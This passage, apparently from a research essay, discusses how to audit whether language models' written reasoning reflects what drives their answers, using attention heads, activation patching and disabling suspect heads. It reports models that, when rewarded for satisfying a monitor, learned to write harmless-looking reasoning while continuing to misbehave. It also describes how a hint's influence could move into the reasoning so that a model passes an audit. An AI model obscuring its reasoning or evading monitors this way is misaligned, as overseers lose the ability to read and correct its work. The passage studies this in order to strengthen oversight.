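Barez and colleagues recommend checking reasoning against activations, but they see practical difficulties. Interventions can change more than researchers intend, detailed methods scale poorly, and those that need less computation give coarse or merely correlational evidence. They suggest training a separate model on paired examples to distinguish reasoning that caused its answer from reasoning that did not. This model would save computation by using only the text, though nobody yet knows whether it would learn a meaningful difference.

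Auditing attention heads requires access to a model's activations, so customers and most outside evaluators could do it only on open models, unless a developer gave them special access. Developers may restrict even the reasoning text. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, and that AISI considered its evaluations less effective and less comparable as a result.

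### Disabling suspect heads

Developers could go further and switch off the heads that carry an unwanted influence. The best evidence that this can work comes from Eshuijs and colleagues, who removed most of the influence of actors' names planted in reviews, with almost no effect on ordinary reviews. But they knew which cue to look for, and their model only had to choose between two labels.

The same heads may be useful in a model that reasons. When Dura and colleagues zeroed heads they had selected for carrying information from reasoning, the model also got much worse at bare equations. Blocking a direct route can also remove a source of corrections. When Kang and colleagues froze GPT-OSS-20B's attention patterns, rather than removing particular heads, the model generally relied more on its text and carried more of the planted errors forward.

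Disabling attention heads requires editing the model's weights or controlling the model while it runs. A developer can do either, but customers of a closed model cannot, and they also cannot check whether the developer has disabled the heads.

Removing the heads that read a hint at the answer position may also cause the computation to move elsewhere. Self-repair can compensate immediately, and further training could rebuild the route. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models easily relearn concepts that developers have removed. The hint's influence could instead shift from the answer position to the reasoning itself, which would be harder to notice. The hint would affect which words the model writes, and the answer would depend on those words. The model would then pass the audit even though its reasoning still didn't mention the hint.

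Training a model to pass an audit carries a similar risk. Barez and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which models rewarded for satisfying a monitor learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while continuing to misbehave. Guan and colleagues explain that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on its models' reasoning so that the text stays informative and legible. A measure of how much answers depend on the written reasoning would probably need the same protection, since a model could learn to score well on it without becoming easier to oversee.

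Head-level tests therefore look more useful for evaluating finished models than for training or repairing them. OpenAI's tests without written reasoning measure what a model can do by answering directly, but not whether it still bypasses its reasoning when it has written some. Crossed prompts and patching could measure this on a fixed set of tasks across successive models. If the direct route became more influential on tasks that once required written steps, developers would know that monitors could read less of the work behind those answers.
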